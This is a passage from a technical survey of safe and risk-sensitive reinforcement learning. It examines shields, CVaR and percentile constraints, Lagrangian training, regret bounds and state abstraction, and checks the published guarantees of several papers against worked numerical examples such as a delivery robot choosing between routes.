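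The measured satisfaction rates are much less informative than the theorem. Each is the share of 15 evaluation episodes that met the requirement, averaged over three training runs. If all 15 episodes succeed, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability is 0.18, so they show only that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.82. That is more than enough for a requirement of 0.5, which needs only 12 successes. But the 0.95 required in Pacman would take 59 episodes without a failure, and the 0.99 required in the gridworld with medics would take 299. An agent that fails in one episode out of ten has a 21 per cent chance of completing 15 without a failure. Pooling the three training runs gives 45 episodes, which can show at most that the average satisfaction probability of three different policies is at least 0.936.

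An apparent violation can also be due to chance. One failure in 15 episodes gives a success rate of 0.933, below both of the stricter requirements, yet an agent that satisfies the 0.99 requirement exactly has a 14 per cent chance of at least one failure. For these two tasks, neither the success of the robust shields nor a near miss by the other shield is conclusive. The measurements mainly show how much enforcing safety reduces reward.

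### Continuous states and a backup controller

A list of states doesn't work for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield for such systems. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and gives a Gaussian estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. The shield combines this model with a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge, whatever the disturbances.

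Before each action, the shield makes the following check.

1. Predict the state after the agent's proposed action.
2. Predict the next N steps under the backup controller, with a region of uncertainty around each predicted state.
3. Carry out the agent's action only if every region lies in the safe area and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, let the backup controller act.

The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as it can return in time. Each step has a fixed tolerance for error, and these add up over the run, so a tolerance of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps limits the failure probability to 0.1. Unlike with a violation budget, the agent cannot use tolerance left over from one state in another.

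The proof needs strong assumptions. The dynamics must be smooth, so that similar states and actions lead to similar results, and the disturbances must stay within known limits. The model's errors must match its predicted uncertainty, and the predicted distributions must be close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that the backup controller and its invariant set are already known, which requires substantial knowledge of the supposedly unknown environment. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics.

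The printed formula also makes the regions of uncertainty too small. It takes the radius from the one-dimensional normal distribution, but Hopper's state has 11 dimensions. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a region of that radius contains about 76 per cent of an 11-dimensional Gaussian distribution, not 99.99 per cent. The error matters less when the safe area has flat boundaries, because the chance of crossing any one of them is still at most 0.0001. But these chances add up over all boundaries and all predicted steps, so the stated limit does not follow from the check as printed.

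The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of safe runs at the end of training for four of the ten tasks. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are common training methods that limit violations only on average.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Cart-pole with target speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
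| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hopper | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

Some runs violated the constraints early in training, but once the shield's model was accurate, there were no violations in any of the ten tasks. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the result describes the backup controller rather than a learned agent. The return of 1,000 is just the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its invariant set.

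*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns the safe region itself from data for a class of MDPs with linear structure. It uses one set of samples to enlarge the region and a separate set to certify it.

### Percentile and CVaR budgets

A percentile specification can be expressed directly as a violation budget. On the augmented state, a run that ends below v counts as a failure, and the budget starts at α. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) traces this use of an augmented state for chance constraints to work by Xu and Mannor in 2011. If runs have a bounded length and only finitely many totals are possible, the robust shield and its soundness theorem apply without changes.

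No published shield for CVaR seems to exist, but one can derive a budget for it from the threshold formula, which *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) also uses, in its version for costs. Suppose that for some threshold b the expected shortfall satisfies

E[(b − X)⁺] ≤ α(b − c).

Dividing E[(b − X)⁺] ≤ α(b − c) by α and subtracting from b gives b − E[(b − X)⁺]/α ≥ c. The CVaR is the maximum of the left-hand side over all b, so it is at least c. Conversely, if the CVaR is at least c, the condition holds when b is the VaR. The specification "CVaR at least c" is therefore a limit on the average of (b − X)⁺, and α(b − c) can serve as the initial budget. Nobody appears to have tested a shield built on this derivation.

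For the delivery robot with α = 0.05 and c = 8.5, the threshold b = 10 is a bad choice because the shield would allow no policy at all. The budget is 0.05 · 1.5 = 0.075. The fast route has an expected shortfall of 0.01 · 10 = 0.1, so the shield would correctly block the policy of always taking it. But the safe route always returns 9, so its shortfall is 1, which is also over the budget. With b = 9, the budget is 0.025, the safe route has no shortfall and the fast route has an expected shortfall of 0.09. The robot may then take the fast route with probability up to 0.025/0.09 = 5/18, which matches the linear program's optimum for the known model.

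Adding an artificial random event to the end of each run in the model lets the existing robust shield enforce this limit. A run with total x counts as a failure with probability (b − x)⁺/(b − L), where L is the worst possible return. The overall failure probability is then the expected shortfall divided by b − L, so its limit is α(b − c)/(b − L). The developer knows the event's probabilities and needs no samples to estimate them. If the true transition probabilities lie in the learned intervals, the soundness theorem guarantees a CVaR of at least c for every policy that the shield allows.

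The developer can build shields for several thresholds from the same data and keep the one that permits the highest return, but must then use that threshold for every run. If two policies meet the specification through different thresholds, a mixture of them can still violate it, because mixing can lower the CVaR. A common threshold prevents this because the expected shortfall of a mixture is the average of the two policies' shortfalls. The guarantee therefore also covers the pooled returns of an agent whose policy changes throughout training.

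The budget can be very small if the worst outcome is severe. For the robot with b = 9 and L = 0, the limit on the artificial failure probability is 0.0028. Even to allow only the safe route, the developer needs data showing that the route's crash probability is below this limit. At 95 per cent confidence, this requires about 1,080 deliveries without a crash. If a crash could return −1,000, the limit would be 0.000025 and the number of deliveries about 121,000. The percentile specification "at least 5 with probability 0.98" requires 149 deliveries in both cases.

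A similar derivation works for variance. For any fixed m, a shield that keeps the expected squared distance from m within a budget of w also keeps the variance at most w. Because unexpectedly good outcomes also increase variance, such a shield might make the robot avoid customers who give large tips.

### Budgets without a model

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the published shield closest to a CVaR budget. The shield budgets expected cost instead of failure probability, and it needs neither a list of states nor a model. A neural network, the cost critic, estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate.

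If the critic's estimates are never off by more than Δ, the theorem guarantees that the expected discounted cost exceeds the initial budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. At γ = 0.99 this is 200Δ. The theorem does not cover CVaR directly, because a shortfall arises only at the end of a run and must not be discounted. But a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to runs of roughly 100 steps, so an excess of 200Δ is a plausible guide. Dividing it by α = 0.05 gives an error of 4,000Δ in the CVaR. To keep that error below 0.1, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.000025 for every action in every state.

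Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli cite results under which Δ tends to zero as training continues, but these do not give its value for a particular trained network. They also prove that the shield preserves optimal behaviour only in deterministic environments. In six simulated robot tasks with three training runs each, ProSh kept the average cost below its limit except for occasional small violations. These tests measure average cost, so they provide no evidence about the worst runs.

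## What does training on a tail objective guarantee?

A shield limits an agent's actions regardless of its goal. Developers can also put the tail specification into the training objective, so that the agent learns to meet it. This approach requires no list of states and works with large neural networks. But its guarantees mostly concern the long-run behaviour of the training process and are much weaker for the policy a developer deploys.

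### Learning from the worst runs

An ordinary policy gradient method runs the current policy many times and then adjusts its parameters to make runs with high returns more likely. The threshold formula gives a similar rule for CVaR. With n sampled runs, returns Xᵢ and an estimated VaR of v̂, the parameters move in the direction

g = (1/(αn)) · Σ (Xᵢ − v̂) · ∇ log P(run i), summed over the runs with Xᵢ < v̂.

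The term ∇ log P(run i) is the change in the parameters that makes run i more likely. Since Xᵢ − v̂ is negative, the update makes bad runs less likely and gives the most weight to the worst ones. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient and the learner does not need to know them.

Wang and colleagues credit Tamar and co-authors with showing in 2015 that this method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. For the delivery robot, this can be the wrong policy. Let q be the probability of taking the fast route. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 9 − 1.8q up to q ≈ 0.96 and 18q − 10 beyond it. A robot that starts at q = 0.97, perhaps because it first trained on the mean, raises its CVaR by taking the fast route more often. It ends at q = 1 with a CVaR of 8, although always taking the safe route (q = 0) would give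 9.

The method also wastes most of its data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that only a fraction α of the sampled runs contributes to the gradient, which can vanish when returns are discrete. A batch of 100 deliveries on the fast route has a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash. Every return is then 10, so no run lies below v̂ and the update is zero.

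The gradient can vanish for a badly behaved agent too. Suppose an untrained robot crashes in 90 per cent of its deliveries. The worst 5 per cent all return 0, so v̂ is 0 and again no run lies below it. The successful deliveries, from which the robot could learn to avoid crashes, don't affect the update. The robot learns nothing from this gradient until it crashes in fewer than 5 per cent of its deliveries. A developer could start with α = 1, which is ordinary training on the mean, and lower α as the robot improves.

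*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the runs, replaces every return above a cap with the cap, and maximises the mean. If the cap equals the VaR of the best policy, this yields the policy with the highest CVaR. The mean capped return is the cap minus the expected shortfall below it, so maximising that mean minimises the same shortfall as the threshold formula. However, nobody knows the right cap in advance. For the robot it is 9, where the fast route scores 8.91 and the safe route 9. With any cap above about 9.09, the fast route scores higher, so setting the cap slightly too high removes the risk aversion.

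Another remedy is to penalise near misses. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies a penalty when a robot comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, which is larger than the distance that counts as a collision. More runs then provide information about risk, but the CVaR limit applies to this penalty and only indirectly to collisions.

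### Learning the whole return distribution

Distributional methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the distribution of the remaining return instead of its mean. The critic can learn from every step of every run, because the remaining return from one state is the next reward plus the remaining return from the next state. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a critic approximates the CVaR of the total discounted cost that follows each action.

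For a fixed policy, the relation between the two distributions is exact. A trained network satisfies it only approximately, and the size of the error is usually unknown. Some methods also assume a shape for the distribution. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) tested the common Gaussian assumption on a simulated four-legged robot. If the cost were Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, it would exceed its limit about once in a billion runs. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

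An accurate critic can still lead to the wrong policy if the agent picks the action with the best CVaR of the remaining return. In the earlier example with two jobs, such an agent always chooses the steady second job, whose own CVaR at α = 0.5 is 4, versus 0 for the risky one. Its total CVaR is then 4 instead of the 5 it could reach with the augmented state.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

Many specifications limit the risk and otherwise ask for a high mean. The standard method is to maximise

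mean + λ · (CVaR − c),

where c is the required CVaR and the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the price of violating it. After each round of training, λ rises if the estimated CVaR is below c and falls if it is above. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that constraining the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean makes the penalty grow faster after violations and relax more slowly afterwards. But the multiplier reacts only once the agent has violated the limit, and Tangri and Calliess point out that such methods offer no bound on violations during training.

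Even training to convergence can miss the best policy. With a required CVaR of 8.5 at α = 0.05, the robot's best policy takes the fast route with probability 5/18, as in the linear program, but this policy does not maximise the penalised objective for any λ. Always taking the fast route maximises that objective when λ is below 0.9, and always taking the safe route does so when λ is above 0.9. If the robot trains fully after every change of λ, it switches between a policy that violates the CVaR requirement and one that is needlessly cautious.

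Fixing the threshold b in the CVaR formula removes this gap, because the constraint then contains only an ordinary expectation. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use this idea to prove that, for fixed thresholds, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, provided some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. Their algorithm then adjusts the thresholds and multipliers around PPO, a standard training method.

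Their convergence theorem does not guarantee that the final policy meets the specification. It shows that the thresholds come close to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help much, and how close they get depends on how well PPO solves each inner problem. The algorithm then returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. For the robot with b = 9, full retraining makes λ hover around 0.5, and the robot takes the fast route in 5/18 of the rounds. Choosing a new round at random before every delivery would reproduce the best policy, but using the policy from a single round for all deliveries gives a 28 per cent chance that the robot always takes the fast route and violates the specification.

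Lee and colleagues also constrain a different quantity, the CVaR of the reward per step. For example, in runs of 100 steps, one agent might lose 1 point once in every run, while another loses 1 point at every step in one run out of a hundred. Both lose a point in 1 per cent of their steps, so without discounting their per-step CVaRs are equal. But the CVaR of the total return at α = 0.05 is −1 for the first agent and −20 for the second.

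Lee and colleagues conclude that their method can strictly prevent violations. Their agents had an average cost of 0 in four navigation tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for unconstrained agents, but each average covers only ten episodes. Ten episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The reward also fell in three of the four tasks, in one case from 24.3 to 2.6.

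### Measured violation rates

Tangri and Calliess provide better evidence, with 30 training runs for each method and task. Their specification is a percentile one, under which the total cost may exceed a limit in at most 2 per cent of runs. Their own method, Canary, replaces the violation rate by a bound that uses only the mean and the variance. Rewritten for returns, Cantelli's inequality guarantees P(X ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α whenever the mean is at least v and

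(mean − v)² ≥ (1/α − 1) · Var(X).

At α = 0.02 the mean must lie seven standard deviations above v. This is so cautious that the fast route would fail even though it returns at least 5 with probability 0.99, because its mean is only 4.9 standard deviations above 5. In exchange, every run helps to estimate the mean and the variance. With N runs per update, the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows like 1/(αN) as the tail shrinks, while that of Canary's estimate stays bounded if most runs incur some cost.

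The table gives the average violation rate over the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of training runs in which this average stayed within the 0.02 limit. EcoAnt is the four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a grid of 16 cells.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.694 (0%) | 0.512 (0%) | 0.308 (0%) |
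| CPO, counting violations | 0.030 (0%) | 0.060 (0%) | 0.041 (7%) |
| CPPO, CVaR with a multiplier | 0.048 (3%) | 0.045 (47%) | 0.354 (0%) |
| CVaR-CPO, CVaR with a distributional critic | 0.038 (0%) | 0.015 (87%) | 0.020 (53%) |
| Canary | 0.002 (100%) | 0.011 (87%) | 0.016 (87%) |

A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the percentile limit at the same level, so an average violation rate above 0.02 proves that some of the policies missed their CVaR limit. Both methods that trained on a CVaR constraint failed to enforce it in nearly every training run on EcoAnt.

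Canary was the most reliable method overall, but its rewards were low. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 without a constraint. On IcyLake it earned 0.67, while CVaR-CPO earned 0.93.

Canary's theorem explains little of its success. Like CPO, Canary keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which bounds how far a single update can overshoot the constraint. This bound contains the factor √(2d) · γ/(1 − γ)², where d is the permitted size of the update. The factor is about 1,400 for d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and it is infinite for the undiscounted costs (γ = 1) used in the experiments. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every training run ended up violating the Cantelli constraint. The violation rates were still mostly acceptable, because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative that a policy can violate the constraint and still meet the percentile specification.

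### Regret in small unknown environments

Stronger theorems exist when the environment has a modest number of states. They bound the regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR over K training episodes:

Regret(K) = Σ [ CVaR of the best policy − CVaR of the policy in episode k ].

If the regret grows only with √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

In 2022, Bastani, Ma and colleagues proved the first such bound for CVaR in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and shifts some probability from every known outcome to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. It then plans with this optimistic model. The resulting policy either does well or produces data that improves the model where it was wrong. Their proof covers a broad class of objectives but excludes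 VaR because VaR is discontinuous.

Wang and colleagues apply optimism to the threshold formula. Their algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall on the augmented state, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. They prove that no algorithm can beat a rate of √(SAK/α) in general, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Their proof compares two actions that succeed with probabilities 1 − α and 1 − α + ε. The actions' CVaRs differ by ε/α, and telling the actions apart takes about α/ε² trials. The learner therefore needs about 1/(αg²) trials to detect a CVaR difference of g, or 8,000 when α = g = 0.05.

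The next table evaluates the leading terms for 1,000 states, 4 actions, runs of H = 100 steps and α = 0.05, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Growth of the regret | Episodes until the average shortfall is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/α | 64 quadrillion |
| Wang and colleagues, any returns | √(SAK)/α | 640 million |
| Wang and colleagues, continuous returns | √(SAK/α) | 32 million |

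The constants and logarithms in Wang and colleagues' theorems multiply their figures by more than 10,000, so even the best bound gives no useful number for a system of this size. The bound in the last row also requires the returns of every policy to have a density above some minimum. The delivery robot doesn't meet this condition because its only returns are 0, 9 and 10. It is an open question whether the better rate holds without the condition.

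### CVaR at every step

Some learning theory concerns iterated CVaR, which follows the recursion

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α of V(s′) }.

Iterated CVaR needs no augmented state, but it is a different objective from the CVaR of the total reward. Suppose a robot does two independent jobs, each of which earns a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, and let α = 0.5. The total is 0 in a quarter of runs, 10 in half and 20 in the rest, so the worst half averages 5. The iterated CVaR is 0, because it counts only the worst half of outcomes at each job. If the robot could take a certain 4 instead, it would do so to maximize iterated CVaR, even though the jobs have the higher CVaR of total reward.

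Iterated CVaR can be more optimistic than the CVaR of the total return, despite its reputation for being more cautious. Suppose chance sends the robot to depot A or depot B with equal probability. Depot B always returns 10, while depot A returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 20 otherwise. At α = 0.5 each depot has a CVaR of 10, so the iterated CVaR is 10. Over all runs, the worst half consists of the 12.5 per cent that return 0 and 37.5 per cent that return 10, so the CVaR of the total return is 7.5. A proof that the iterated CVaR is at least 8.5 would therefore not establish the same lower bound for the CVaR of the total return.

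*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) recommends iterated CVaR for tasks such as flying an unmanned helicopter, where the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every stage. Its regret bound also grows with √K, but it contains the smaller of two factors, 1/√(α^(H−1)) and 1/√w, where w is the smallest nonzero probability of any policy visiting any state. For α = 0.05 and ten steps, the first factor is about 700,000. The second is 1,000 if w is one in a million. A state that the agent almost never visits can determine the iterated CVaR, but the agent has to visit that state to learn about it.

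A simulator that can start in any state avoids this problem. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) shows that about SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) samples are enough to come within ε of the best iterated CVaR. Its lower bound is smaller by a factor of roughly 1/α. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 and ε = 5 (a twentieth of the range of possible returns when rewards are between 0 and 1), the upper bound is 6.4 trillion samples and the lower bound is 300 billion, again without constants.

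### Learning from corrupted feedback

Ni and Lai consider an agent that does not observe its rewards. After each episode, a person compares the run with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may flip up to C of these answers. The agent must infer the reward from the answers and also learn the transitions. Up to constants and logarithms, their 2026 bound on the regret for C ≥ 1 is

(D/κ) · √(K/α) + DC/(κα) + (H/α) · (SA + S√(AK)).

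Here D is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how clearly the answers reflect differences in reward. Random errors in the answers add a factor of only 1/√α. The flipped answers add a factor of 1/α, since they may be the ones about runs in the tail. The last term comes from learning the transitions. For the system in the table of regret bounds, that term alone requires about 6.4 quadrillion episodes, ten million times as many as Wang and colleagues' bound for any returns. One reason is that Ni and Lai allow different transition probabilities at every step.

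The theorem assumes exact planning, which restricted the experiments to a tiny problem. The agent chooses one of nine controllers, and chance then produces one of four outcomes, so there are only 36 transition probabilities to learn. Ni and Lai ran ten trials of 6,000 episodes at α = 0.2, with 20 flipped answers and four kinds of attack. Their method gives less weight to comparisons that the agent is still very uncertain about.

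| Average total regret | Transitions known | Transitions unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and Lai's method | 2,603–2,700 | 3,559–3,630 |
| Same method with equal weights | 5,367–5,505 | 5,943–6,026 |

Weighting roughly halved the regret when the transitions were known, and having to learn them raised the weighted method's regret by about a third. A third method, which ignored the possibility of flipped answers, sometimes had lower regret than the other two. Yet with unknown transitions and 60 or more flips, its confidence sets excluded the true model in every trial, so low regret does not show that a method has learned the environment correctly.

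### From low regret to a deployed policy

A regret bound limits the total shortfall across all the policies used in training, but a certificate has to cover a single policy. With returns between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 after a million episodes is an average shortfall of 0.001 per episode. The same total could also come from 1,000 episodes with the worst possible policy, possibly including the last episode.

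Wang and colleagues mention that the usual way to obtain a single policy is to mix all the training policies with equal weight. But a robot that draws one of these policies afresh before every delivery can have a lower CVaR than any of them, as with the earlier mixtures of the two routes. If the robot instead draws one policy and keeps it, its expected CVaR over possible draws equals the policies' average, but it may draw a bad policy.

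The regret bound also limits only how far the agent falls short of the best achievable CVaR. If no policy reaches 8.5, an agent with zero regret still violates the requirement "CVaR at least 8.5". The training algorithm's estimate cannot certify that the agent meets the requirement, because optimistic algorithms are designed to overestimate CVaR and a certificate needs a lower bound.

Testing the frozen policy on fresh runs is a direct way to check whether it meets the specification. For a limit of 0.02, the required 149 violation-free runs are enough however the agent trained and whether or not the training converged. Good training makes passing more likely. A final policy with Canary's average violation rate on EcoAnt, 0.002, would pass with probability 0.74. One with the rate measured on IcyLake, 0.016, would also meet the specification but would pass with probability only 0.09. To certify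 such a policy, a developer must either run a longer test or train for a stricter limit than the specification requires.

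## Can a huge state space be reduced without losing the tail?

Fresh test runs can certify a finished policy, but small tail levels require a great many runs. An alternative is abstraction, which groups the many concrete states of an environment into a few abstract ones, so that an algorithm can check the specification on a small explicit-state model. A bound on the difference between this model and the real environment then extends the result to that environment.

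Some states can be grouped without losing the tail. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the classic condition, called bisimulation. Two states may share a group if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of next states with the same probability. For example, the model can leave out a parcel's colour if it affects neither the robot's rewards nor its risks. The return distribution F then stays the same for any policy that ignores colour, so percentile, variance and CVaR results carry over exactly.

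Grouping states that are similar but not equivalent can distort the tail even if every average is right. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries a day and earns 1 for each success. On 5 per cent of days the streets are icy all day, and each delivery fails with probability 0.2. On other days none fail. A model that leaves out the weather gives every delivery a failure probability of 0.01, which is the correct average.

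| Daily return | With weather | Without weather |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Variance | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Probability of at least 9 | 0.969 | 0.996 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 8.0 | 8.9 |

The small model wrongly passes the specification "at least 9 with probability 0.98" because it treats failures as independent. Actual failures cluster, since ice in the morning means ice in the afternoon.

### Distilling a neural policy into a small MDP

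In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) learn the grouping from data. They start with a trained neural policy in an unknown environment with continuous states. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to convert each concrete state into a short string of bits. It also learns transition probabilities and rewards for these abstract states, and a simpler policy that imitates the original. A model checker can then analyse the resulting small MDP. The guarantees apply only to the simpler policy, so the developer has to deploy it instead of the original.

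Two numbers measure the abstraction error. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real and the abstract reward. The transition loss L_P is the average total variation distance between the real and the abstract distribution of the next abstract state. Both averages run over the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. For the discounted probability of reaching a goal, the two models then differ on average by at most

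γ · L_P/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. A similar bound that includes L_R covers the expected discounted return, and the method also handles reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Delgrange and colleagues give no bound for variance or CVaR.

The true transition loss is hard to measure, so they estimate an upper bound by averaging, over all steps, 1 minus the probability that the abstract model gave to what happened next. By their PAC formula, ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps are enough for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, which is about 33,400 steps for their choices of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are correlated. A robot that spends thousands of steps in one room gives little information about the other rooms, so a sound estimate needs widely spaced steps or many separate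 runs.

The experiments covered five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft. The abstract models used 9 to 16 bits, enough for 512 to 65,536 states. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The reward loss was low, but the measured transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases.

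Losses of this size give almost no guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues describe them as upper bounds on the difference in value, but the losses must first be multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 for any discount factor γ above one half. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so a loss of 0.2 limits the difference between two probabilities to 19.8, when it can never exceed 1. With that loss, the bound is below 1 only if γ is below 5/6, where events more than about six steps away count for little. The bound also applies to an average over all visited states. If runs last 100 steps, the starting state accounts for one step in 100, so the bound for that state alone is 100 times larger.

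The real error may be much smaller, because the estimate also counts the environment's randomness as error. If a fair coin decides the next state and the model gives each outcome a probability of one half, the true loss is 0 and the estimate is 0.5.

Later work improved the training more than the form of the guarantee. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, include the error bound in the training objective. Their method distils policies up to ten times faster, generally with a better abstraction, and they used the results to check how soon an agent fails. However, the losses are still averages. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains a separate policy for each room of a large environment, derives a PAC guarantee for each distilled policy, and computes a plan for moving between the rooms. This keeps every model small,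 but the errors accumulate along the route. If the success probability in each of five rooms is off by 0.01, the probability for the whole route can be off by almost 0.05, about the size of the whole tail at α = 0.05.

### Why an average error is not enough

Suppose we pair every concrete run with an abstract one, and the returns X and Y of a pair differ by ε on average. For any threshold b, the shortfalls (b − X)⁺ and (b − Y)⁺ differ by no more than X and Y do. The expected shortfalls therefore differ by at most ε. The threshold formula divides the expected shortfall by α, so

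| CVaR_α(X) − CVaR_α(Y) | ≤ ε/α.

The difference reaches this limit when all the error lies in the tail. If an abstraction of the fast route leaves out crashes, 99 per cent of the paired deliveries agree exactly and the rest differ by 10, so the average difference ε is 0.1. The mean is then off by 0.1, while the CVaR is off by 2 at α = 0.05 and by 10, the whole range, at α = 0.01. To keep the CVaR error below 0.1 at α = 0.01, ε would have to be below 0.001.

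In the icy-streets example, the best possible pairing of days has an average difference of about 0.10 deliveries. At α = 0.05, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.0 on the CVaR error, and the actual error is 0.9.

A bound on the difference between expected returns can't serve as ε here, because the expected returns in that example are identical, so the bound could be 0 while the CVaRs differ. Delgrange and colleagues' losses are more useful because they average absolute errors over concrete states, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. The model without weather, for example, has a transition loss of 0.019 per delivery. But in the simulation lemma for CVaR, the errors of all steps add up, and the guarantee is vacuous once their sum reaches α. For runs of 100 steps and α = 0.05, the transition loss would have to be below 0.0005, which is 1/400 of the lowest typical value they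 measured. Their estimate of the loss could fall that low only if the abstract model predicted almost every next state with near certainty.

Average losses are also a poor guide to errors in states that the policy rarely visits. Delgrange and colleagues bound the difference in value between two concrete states in the same group, and their bound contains 1 divided by the probability of visiting each state. A state that accounts for one step in 10,000 therefore multiplies the bound by 10,000.

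*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of the damage this can do. An agent usually enters an ordinary state, but with a small probability p it enters a dangerous one, and its abstraction treats the two as the same. One action gives a reward of 2 in the ordinary state and −2/p in the dangerous one, so with p = 0.01 the loss is 200. If the current policy tries the action once in 1,000 visits, the loss occurs in one run out of 100,000 and hardly affects the training data. The agent may then switch to always taking the action because it sees the reward of 2. Ignoring any other rewards, the mean becomes −0.02 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 becomes −38.4.

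Their remedy is to limit how much the policy can change in one update. Each action's new probability must lie between 2 − C and C times its old one, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action with probability 0.001 needs 16 updates to become more likely than not, which gives the agent time to encounter the danger and correct its abstraction. Under further conditions on the losses, they prove that the expected return improves up to a controlled error, but they do not prove the same for the tail.

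### A simplified sensor model

Pariente and Indelman use a simplified model to bound the CVaR from above and below. They study partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives only noisy observations and plans with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. In their experiments, they keep the environment's transitions and simplify the sensor model by replacing a mixture of between 290 and 7,000 Gaussians with a single Gaussian.

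For each of three tasks, Pariente and Indelman used 600 simulated runs to compare a fixed sequence of actions that avoids a dangerous area with one that enters it. In Light-Dark, an agent crosses a square area where it can see well only near beacons. In Laser Tag, a robot chases an opponent using eight noisy distance measurements. In Push, a robot moves an object to a target.

Their limit for bad outcomes puts some weight on the worst possible return, and the table shows that weight at α = 0.5. The calculation adds a sampling error of 0.05 to the model error ε. Because their definition of total variation distance doubles ε, the fourth column repeats the calculation with ε/2. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the dangerous sequence and the second is for the safe one.

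| Task | ε | Weight of the worst return | Weight with ε halved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Dark | 0.38, 0.36 | 0.86, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.46 | 20.9 times |
| Laser Tag | 0.52, 0.53 | 1, 1 | 0.62, 0.63 | 8.9 times |
| Push | 0.24, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.34, 0.30 | 7.6 times |

These bounds are wide for a tail that contains half of all runs. At α = 0.1, the weight is 1 in every case, even with ε halved. The speed-up also depends on how long the original sensor model took to evaluate, and evaluating thousands of Gaussians is slow.

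Even so, the reported brackets separated the safe sequence from the dangerous one in all three tasks, at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. This was possible because Pariente and Indelman replaced the worst possible return with the worst return among the simulated runs. In Laser Tag, the true worst return would have given the same useless limit for both sequences.

The theorem for this replacement fails in a simple case. Suppose the simplified model of the fast route omits crashes, so all 600 simulated deliveries return 10. Their definition gives ε = 0.02, and adding the sampling error brings the total above α = 0.05. The theorem then guarantees a CVaR of at least 10 with a confidence of about 0.93, but the true CVaR is 8, so the guarantee is always wrong. The proof shows that most runs are no worse than the worst simulated return, but the CVaR also depends on the few runs that are worse, and nothing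 limits how bad those can be. Their version that uses the true worst return does not have this defect.

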